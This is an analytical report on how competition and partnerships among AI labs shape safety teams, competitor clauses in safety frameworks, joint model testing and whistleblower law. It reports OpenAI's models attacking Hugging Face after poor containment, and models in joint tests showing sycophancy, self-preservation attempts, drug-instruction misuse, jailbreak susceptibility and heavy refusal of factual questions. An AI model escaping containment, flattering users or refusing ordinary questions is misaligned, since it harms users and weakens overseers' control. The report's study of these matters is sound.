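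Suppliers can also refuse customers. According to Microsoft's *Claude models*, Anthropic alone decides which Foundry customers may use its most restricted models, Mythos, and gives priority to defensive cybersecurity. Microsoft's Grok cards contain warnings and required safeguards, but no minimum safety score a model must meet to stay on sale.

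## Hiring, safety rules and joint testing among rival labs

The labs that supply Microsoft hire one another's safety researchers, write safety rules that depend on what their rivals do, and have occasionally tested one another's models. A decision at one lab can therefore help or hurt a rival's safety team.

### Safety researchers who change labs

Dario Amodei's quarrel over the Microsoft contract was one reason a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2020. According to Fortune (2025), they also worried that the company was putting commercial success ahead of safety. Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021.

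Some of OpenAI's later safety leaders also joined rival labs. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, the month he resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team, and continued his alignment research there. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete. He stayed about six months before moving to Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former safety lead, also went to Thinking Machines Lab.

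In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro for the job. He had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate", The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported. Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". Six months later OpenAI and the Financial Times were disputing whether the Preparedness team still existed.

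That salary is the top of the range for one senior post, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary safety researcher earns. Figures on retention are even scarcer. The closest is Daniel Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's AGI safety staff, which roughly halved, but it does not show how many of those who left joined a rival and how many stopped doing safety work.

A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic is still working on AI safety, but the field can be worse off if such moves leave one lab short of staff. Suppose two labs each have ten safety researchers and a 10% chance of missing a serious fault in their next model. Suppose also that gaining five researchers halves that chance and losing five doubles it. If five people move from the first lab to the second, the first lab's chance rises to 20% and the second's falls to 5%. The chance that at least one lab misses a fault rises from 19%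 to 24%.

The example assumes that researchers are equally useful wherever they work. Leike complained that OpenAI neglected safety, and a researcher whose findings managers ignore may lose little by leaving. Researchers who move also take their experience with them. Scandinaro could bring to OpenAI what he learned at Anthropic about running tests, though he would have to leave confidential results behind.

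Being able to move should also give safety staff some power over their employers, because a researcher who can quickly find the same work at a rival has less to fear from arguing about a launch date. OpenAI's advertised salary suggests that such researchers are hard to find.

However, there is little evidence that departures have changed a lab's behaviour. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after the team's leaders resigned, and a lab can replace people who leave one at a time or do without them. OpenAI's staff protested together to bring Altman back in 2023, but safety researchers have not put that kind of collective pressure on a lab over a release.

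The most consequential departure led to the founding of a competitor, Anthropic. It published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with such a framework in May 2024, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic believes its policy got OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The order of events is consistent with that, but governments were also asking labs to explain their safety practices at the time, as the UK did before its 2023 summit.

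Anthropic also became a strong competitor, and in the race model an additional competitor makes every lab less careful. Its founders left OpenAI partly over commercial pressure, and by 2026 Anthropic's rapid growth was a large source of that pressure on the staff who stayed there.

### What the competitor clauses say

After rival labs published safety frameworks, each lab had to decide what to do if another ignored its framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all adopted some form of competitor clause, but the clauses work differently.

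OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 comes closest to permitting a lab to lower its safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another lab has developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that type of risk. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's and share information to show that they are.

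When OpenAI published the clause, critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, focused on the line that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). The conditions follow immediately in OpenAI's announcement and are fairly strict on paper.

Rivals can also influence routine decisions under the framework. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework requires OpenAI to announce a change only under the competitor clause, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's own model look acceptable in an ordinary review without any announcement.

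OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The 2025 version said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. OpenAI was also introducing monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. An overhead that large is a good reason to watch whether competitors adopt similar safeguards.

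Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and vaguer than OpenAI's and does not set similar conditions. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company used them. It said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

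Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, most recently in April 2026. frontierrisk thought the new version was better overall but called its governance section "thin" and said the framework still relied on Google's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's version mostly tells the company when it must be more careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

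- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
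- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

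These commitments don't cover the situation that worries most people, in which several labs are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then be neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals, so neither of the first two commitments would apply. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this, but it has not promised to.

| Company and version | Effect of a rival's conduct | Who decides | What it must publish |
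|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower safeguards for one type of risk if a rival lacks comparable ones | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The fact that it has made the change, with information showing it is still safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must delay if clearly ahead or if all close rivals are careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a trust if rivals' risks are a major reason for going ahead | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a comparison of competitors if that reasoning matters |
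| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May make its own safeguards depend on whether others adopt them | Google's internal reviewers and managers | No announcement tied to the clause |

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's earlier policy had a simpler rule that did not depend on what competitors were doing. The first version, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models got ahead of its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set capability levels, listed the protections each level required to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide them.

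Anthropic (2026) replaced that rule on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

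This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry changed a lab's safety rules, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful labs pause while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected that problem later.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would release models whenever it found its own arguments convincing. But he also thought Anthropic had already changed some of the old requirements when they became inconvenient. If so, the promise to pause was weaker than it looked, and the new policy may more accurately describe how the company already made decisions.

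In some ways the new policy requires more. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version, but it must say that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

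Anthropic also has to publish safety goals and grade itself on them. It wants these goals to protect work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". That could help a safety team that needs engineers from other groups, since missing a published goal is embarrassing. But Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, and it can change them.

Safety staff had a much simpler argument to make under the old rule. They had to show that a model had reached a threshold and that the safeguards were not ready, and the policy specified what managers had to do next. Now they may also have to argue about competitors, whose safeguards they cannot inspect. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause even when none of its competitor commitments applied, so staff can still argue for a pause in those cases, but the policy does not guarantee one.

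No rule required it to, but Anthropic has since delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident.

### Does one lab's restraint reduce the total risk?

The argument for competitor clauses is strongest for misuse. If one of three equally capable models will help someone make a biological weapon, strong filters on the other two protect almost nobody. A careful lab would then spend money and lose customers for little benefit, and it might also lose the influence and research budget that could have made the industry safer. Anthropic's explanation for the February change rests largely on this last point.

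The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a lab. Each model that might escape its test environment adds its own risk, whatever competitors are doing. If three labs each have a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%. If one lab stops, that chance falls to just under 10%. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had not contained them properly, and the attack would have been no less harmful if a competitor had been careless too.

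OpenAI's clause could account for this difference, since lowering containment would probably violate its requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase. The decision still depends on whether the people applying the requirement recognize the difference.

The main argument against the clauses is that one lab's exception can trigger the next. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the other lab's would prevent this if everyone measured safeguards the same way, but labs know their own protections in detail and see only what competitors publish about theirs.

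Suppose two labs each rate their own safeguards at 8 out of 10, and each rates its rival's safeguards two points lower than the rival does. The first lab sees its rival at 6 and cuts its own safeguards to 7, still above the rival. The second lab now sees the first at 5 and cuts to 6. The first then sees the second at 4 and cuts to 5. Each lab can sincerely claim to be the more careful one, and each cut may be too small to look like a meaningful increase in risk. Announcing every cut publicly would slow this down by giving outsiders a chance to object.

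The labs do not seem able to check each other well enough to rule this out. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman called for common standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, saying the company was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It is therefore hard to see how OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards were worse, as its own clause requires.

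OpenAI suggested a shared measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and published its own models' progress on it. Labs could use it with other tests to decide when a model needs more safeguards. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity measures how capable a model is, so a lab would still need another way to find out how well a rival protects its models.

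### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which put OpenAI's models into simulated situations with some of the external safeguards switched off to see how the models themselves behaved.

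The tests checked models for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), attempts to preserve themselves, willingness to help with misuse, and whistleblowing. They also checked whether models had the skills to undermine safety tests and human oversight.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall as well aligned as its own models or better. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying, especially on misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also put o4-mini in the weaker group on misuse, and reported that these models sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

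In its half of the joint testing, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. The Claude models were also easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

A competitor has a reason to make its rival look bad, and each team chose its own tests. But Anthropic published a result that favoured OpenAI's best reasoning model over its own products, which makes its criticism of GPT-4o more believable. A rival's testers are also not under pressure to meet a launch date and do not report to the managers responsible for the model.

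The exercise was less useful for the problems that safety teams face before a release, because the models were already public and no result could have delayed a launch. By the time OpenAI published its findings, it had released GPT-5, which it said was much better on problems such as sycophancy. Anthropic's published findings probably did not cause that improvement, since GPT-5 came out first. Both companies called the exercise a pilot, so neither had promised to repeat it.

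Testing before release would be more useful, but a lab would have to show its unreleased model to a competitor, who could learn what was coming and when. Outside evaluators avoid much of that problem, and the labs moved in that direction a year later. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on companies to slow the pace of their most advanced models and proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

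An outside evaluator with an employee's access could see the same early results as the internal safety team, and might be able to publish findings that the team can report only to its managers. This would depend largely on who chose and paid the evaluators and whether they could publish without the lab's permission.

### The Frontier Model Forum and a new standards body

The labs' longest-running joint organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes reports on good practice. Its report on safeguards describes ways to check whether they work, including internal safety teams, outside red teams and bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults. According to the report, some developers have begun writing structured arguments for a model's safety, as companies in other industries do.

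The Forum presents these as possible approaches, so a member that uses only some of them is not breaking a promise. A safety team can still cite the reports to its managers as evidence that competitors have agreed a method is worthwhile.

In 2026 the labs began planning a stronger arrangement. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body to test advanced models before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Industry would pay for the body, the government would oversee it, and independent experts would staff it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

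The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without that oversight, the body could start sooner, but its members would have to enforce the rules on themselves. Meta, whose chief executive opposed the idea, could stay out.

Competition law complicates such plans, because rivals that agree to slow down may be restricting competition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company did not think it needed a legal exemption for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But those talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not about a wider agreement to slow development. The clauses in the labs' frameworks partly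 substitute for such an agreement, since each lab can state, without negotiating, what it would do if the others were careful.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, organised by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, is the broadest of these arrangements. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November 2026. Ten companies also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Hugging Face signed a few months after OpenAI's models had attacked it.

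ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models promised to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, create ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments, developers and researchers also agreed to build a common method for evaluating risks and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository. They promised better early warnings of serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of a system.

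A shared repository could partly solve the problem with competitor clauses by letting labs compare results in a standard format, but only for companies that take part. Google and Meta have not signed, and neither have the United States or China, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. OpenAI and Anthropic would still know relatively little about one of their closest rivals.

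Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French government's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Of the promises, the one to strengthen internal oversight most directly concerns safety teams, but ABC Color's account of it mentions no minimum staffing, budget or power to stop a release. OpenAI could argue that it had already strengthened its safety teams that July by putting them under the head of research.

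## What interviews, headcounts and publication records can show about cause

Outsiders can seldom check whether a reorganisation weakened a safety team or, as OpenAI might argue of its own, strengthened it. Most of the known cases at Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI became public because someone leaked a recording, resigned in public or testified in court. Teams that grow rarely make the news. The cases can therefore show that a partnership or a rival's launch has sometimes hurt a responsible-AI team, but not how often this happens or how the team would have fared otherwise.

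Researchers have tried to get a wider view by interviewing staff at many companies and by counting people, papers and safeguards.

### What 161 studies found

The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest. In more than 120 of its 161 studies, researchers reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

Practitioners often described their teams as severely understaffed. Managers assigned engineers and data scientists to build models first, leaving few people for fairness tests. Designers and policy specialists were scarce and had little job security. Many staff worked beyond their formal roles to fill the gaps, which researchers often cite as a cause of burnout.

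Responsible-AI staff usually had to work within timetables and budgets set by product groups or model developers, and some said they could test for bias only superficially as a result. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups were worse off than large technology companies because they were struggling to survive and few had a dedicated team.

The review also found progress. In early studies, many developers had never considered whether fairness was relevant to their work. By 2024 and 2025, most surveyed practitioners knew their company had rules, some companies had replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists, and a few judged employees partly on how well they documented their models. These improvements came while competition in AI was growing fastest, so they are evidence against the claim that competition has shrunk responsible-AI work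 everywhere.

The studies are better at explaining how pressure works than at measuring it. Most relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people each. Only three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. An interviewee can describe a rushed launch but can't observe how it would have gone without the rush. The 120 similar findings also can't be counted as 120 independent confirmations, because the profession is small and some people may have spoken to several research teams.

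Deng and colleagues also found little research on generative AI or on frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where they expect pressures to differ from those at established companies. Most of the studies, which run to August 2025, are about older predictive systems.

All nine reviewers had written studies that met the review's inclusion criteria, and most worked at Microsoft Research. Their main finding reflects poorly on employers like Microsoft, so their jobs probably didn't soften it much. Their findings of progress deserve a little more caution, although university researchers took part in 87% of the underlying studies.

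### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. This gap can develop without anyone lying. For example, a company under pressure from customers, journalists or regulators publishes principles and hires a team to apply them. When the team's requests begin to delay products, managers let product groups ignore the requests but keep the principles and the team in place. In a large company with separate departments, even employees may believe the policy is working.

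Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The interviewees were much better at finding problems than at getting them fixed. Measuring a fault requires little sacrifice from a product group, but fixing it can mean losing a feature or missing a launch date. The ethics staff owned no products, so product managers usually had the final say.

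Colleagues told one applied scientist, brought in to help with a major launch, that the product would ship in three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these had not prevented the decoupling of policy from practice. In another case, ethics staff wanted to restrict some sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product group refused because it wanted to sell the feature, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system.

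Ethics staff got further when they appealed to concerns the company already had. Citing regulation worked best, and one interviewee said one lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of objecting executives. Others presented their work as quality control, since businesses do not want a chatbot that invents facts or insults customers. Staff also had more power during a public scandal.

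Problems that fitted none of these arguments usually went unaddressed. A product manager who worked on fairness saw "virtually no way" to get a fix approved if it carried no legal risk and made the product perform much worse. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Relying on the law also had a drawback. Some interviewees said compliance had taken staff away from work such as helping users understand an AI system's decisions.

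This evidence fits the prediction that safety work grows where failures cost a company money, but it is less useful for separating the effects of rivalry from those of a weak economy. A few interviewees said product groups were racing to add generative AI, whether their own or a supplier's, and some worried that investment in ethics was not keeping up. But several interviewees had lost their jobs in layoffs, and others said product groups had stopped cooperating as money got tighter. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's launch and during mass layoffs at the large technology companies, so an ethics specialist whose request a manager turned down could not easily tell whether rivalry or the weak economy was responsible.

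### The same complaints before ChatGPT

Interviews from before the race help check whether it caused the problems responsible-AI teams face. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most organisations acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators, and it was often unclear who was responsible for the work. Eleven of the 26 did it in their own time, and 14 worked alone. Some won support by asking in meetings what would happen if journalists found out. By October 2020, some interviewees had left their organisations.

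Responsible-AI teams commonly had weak authority three years before ChatGPT and before most of the large deals between technology companies and AI labs. Partnerships and rivalry may have made the problem worse, but they did not create it.

Only five of Ahlawat and colleagues' 26 interviewees were contractors or volunteers, which suggests that companies had begun paying for the work, but the difference from Rakova and colleagues' interviews could also come from how each study chose people. Rakova and colleagues interviewed people on four continents, while Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only people in the United States and found some of them by searching LinkedIn for headings such as "responsible AI", which would miss many volunteers.

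Vaast, whose study Deng and colleagues describe, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, so differences in recruitment can't explain changes between the two rounds. The practitioners thought people in the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But ChatGPT, the layoffs and new proposals for AI laws all arrived between the rounds, and any of them might explain the change. People can also take a subject more seriously without giving its specialists more staff or power.

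### What product managers gain by shipping

Product managers often decide what happens to an ethics team's findings. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. One interviewee said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff", so holding back a product could hurt a manager's career. Others assumed that another team had already checked the product. The product managers thought their bosses made the ethical decisions, although engineers and ethics specialists tend to think product managers make them.

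In the survey, people whose employers had committed leaders, responsible-AI principles or a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of eight responsible practices. The largest effect was for adversarial testing, a form of red teaming. Smith and colleagues describe this testing as about 14 times more likely at companies with a generative AI policy.

The odds of having taken responsible-AI training were 7.06 times as high among people whose employers had principles as among the others. Reading this odds ratio as "7.06 times as likely" overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and they grow faster than the chance itself. For example, if 25% of the others had taken the training, their odds would be one to three. Multiplying those odds by 7.06 gives a share of about 70%, which is 2.8 times as high as 25%.

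The survey also cannot show whether having a policy leads a company to start red teaming or whether companies with red teams are more likely to write policies. Google funded the research, and all the answers were self-reported. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in information technology, and people could qualify just by using a chatbot at work, so the survey is weak evidence about companies that build frontier models.

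Even so, the result on incentives is useful for judging the effects of competition. Clear incentives were associated with audits, bias tests and red teaming, but had no statistically significant link to protecting private data or documenting models, which one person can do with few resources. If a rival's launch increases the rewards for shipping, the checks that need more resources should be cut back first, and a similar prediction follows from the race view.

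### Counting staff and papers

Counts avoid some of the problems with interviews. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI governance roles grew by 17% in 2025, and that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Businesses named gaps in knowledge (59%) and tight budgets (48%) as their main obstacles. These figures cover businesses in general, so growth at banks and hospitals could hide cuts at a few AI companies. A company may also adopt a policy that doesn't match what it does.

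The companies' own figures are patchy. Microsoft counted full-time and part-time staff together in its totals of 350 and 400, then stopped publishing a comparable number. The estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff roughly halved comes from one former employee.

Even a good headcount would need to be compared with something, such as the number of AI releases. If a company increases its reviewers from 200 to 240 while doubling its AI releases, it has 20% more reviewers but 40% fewer per release.

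Safety's share of a lab's publications may not show whether its researchers are moving to other subjects, because labs choose what to keep secret, and competition gives them a reason to hide work that makes models more capable. If a lab publishes 100 papers one year, 20 of them on safety, and 30 the next, 15 of them on safety, safety's share rises from 20% to 50% even though the lab has published fewer safety papers. The number of safety papers could also fall because a lab restricts what its safety staff may publish, as Miles Brundage complained that OpenAI did.

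Papers also appear months after the work, so a team's papers can keep coming out after the company has closed the team. They mostly reflect alignment research. Red teams and release reviewers write internal reports, so a company could cut half of those staff without any change in its publication record.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies twice a year on their safety practices. The institute collects evidence on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then grade each company in six areas. The July edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover OpenAI's summer reorganisation or its pauses in training.

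| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey hold the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, but not answering also lowers a company's grade, because answering the survey is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is closer to a political position than a safety practice. Mistral, which makes open-weight models, objected that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI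 Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average grades. It added two indicators this time, on military use and on responses to serious incidents. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could therefore reflect worse behaviour, the new indicators or a change in the experts' judgement.

The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Meta is the most interesting of the four for the question of cause because it retreated without a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI. This suggests that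 rivalry may be enough to make a company weaken its promises, even without a partner.

The index is much less helpful for studying the effects of partnership. It doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, and none of its indicators measures the size of safety teams.

### Other explanations

Each of the main explanations fits at least one case well, and each makes a different prediction about what else should have changed.

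| Explanation | A case it fits | What else should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Microsoft's ethics and society team, October 2022 | Teams shrink first in groups that are adopting the partner's model |
| Rivalry | Google's reviews after ChatGPT | Reviews get shorter after a rival's launch, with or without a partner |
| Company-wide layoffs | The end of Microsoft's ethics and society team, March 2023 | Other small teams that earn no revenue close at the same time |
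| Cost cutting | Meta's automated risk reviews | Cheaper methods replace staff even when no launch is near |
| A maturing profession | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Specialists elsewhere in the company increase as the old team shrinks |
| Political change | Meta's reviews in 2025 | Work on bias and misinformation shrinks more than work on cybersecurity |
| Personal conflict | The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team | Losses follow one leader, and similar teams at other companies do not change |

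If a company dismissed a tenth of its employees at random, the chance of all seven members of a particular team losing their jobs would be one in ten million. If it closed a tenth of its teams at random instead, the chance would be one in ten. Companies often close whole teams, so Microsoft's layoff of all seven members of an ethics team is weaker evidence of hostility to ethics work than it looks.

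The explanations also overlap. Meta cut jobs in 2026 partly to offset its other investments while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An analyst who treated those layoffs as a separate cause from rivalry and subtracted their effect would also remove some of the effect of rivalry.

Political change is also hard to isolate because it affects all American companies at once, as does a major launch such as ChatGPT. Meta's separate arrangements for EU products offer a possible test. If reviews became weaker in the United States but not in Europe, politics or law would explain the change better than competition would.

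### A comparison that could separate them

The standard way to estimate a deal's effect is to compare how staffing changed over the same period at a company that made a deal and a similar company that did not. Suppose a technology company has five responsible-AI staff for every 100 AI employees before it invests in a lab and three afterwards, while a similar company without a deal goes from five to four. Both lost one for shared reasons, such as a weak economy, so the deal accounts for the first company's additional loss of one. This works only if the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

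The AI industry breaks that condition in several ways. For one, companies do not make deals at random. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's models because it was eager to put AI into its products, and that eagerness might have led it to shrink its ethics team even if it had built the models itself.

The deals also affect companies that did not make them. OpenAI developed ChatGPT with computing power from Microsoft, and ChatGPT's success led Google to declare its code red. In the example, suppose half of the second company's loss came from rivalry that the deal set off. The deal would then have caused the first company to lose 1.5 staff per 100, but the comparison shows only one. The comparison would also miss the 0.5 staff per 100 that the second company lost because of the deal.

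Microsoft, Amazon and Google all now have stakes in at least one independent lab, which leaves Meta as almost the only large American company for comparison. It is also unclear when to start measuring a partnership's effects. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, but the pressure on its ethics team came three years later.

Comparisons inside one company would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could check whether the Microsoft product groups that adopted OpenAI's models early lost more ethics staff in 2022 and 2023 than those that adopted them late. Both sets of groups would have faced the same layoffs, politics and chief executive. To study rivalry, researchers could check whether pre-release reviews got shorter in the weeks after a competitor's launch. Microsoft does enough of these reviews that researchers could detect a fairly small change, but it has not published how long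 they take.

Public data are unlikely to fill these gaps soon. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Computing power was among the areas where the most information was missing, and without that information outsiders cannot check what share of a lab's chips its safety team receives.

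For now, the strongest evidence of cause is what managers said when they made a decision. John Montgomery's recorded explanation to Microsoft's ethics team, Google's slides from after ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic's statement about competition each link a specific change to a specific pressure. Journalists obtained the first two from inside the companies.

A regulator would get most of the missing data, without waiting for a leak, if it issued an order like the FTC's in 2024 but included Meta and asked for monthly staff numbers and the length of each safety review.

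## Laws, board powers and contract terms that protect safety staff

Data from a regulator would help outsiders see when a company had weakened its safety team, but the team would still need some power to resist. Laws, boards and contracts can each provide a little. Most existing protections cover staff who work on catastrophic risks but not those who work on bias or harm to artists.

### California's whistleblower rules

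California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). They may change the framework but must publish their reasons. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

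The whistleblower rules protect safety staff most directly. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief the board every quarter on staff reports and the company's responses.

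The quarterly reports could have helped at OpenAI, where a director learned only by chance that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India. But an employee would have needed grounds to call the test a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Rosie Campbell, who complained about the test in court, said the model did not pose a huge risk.

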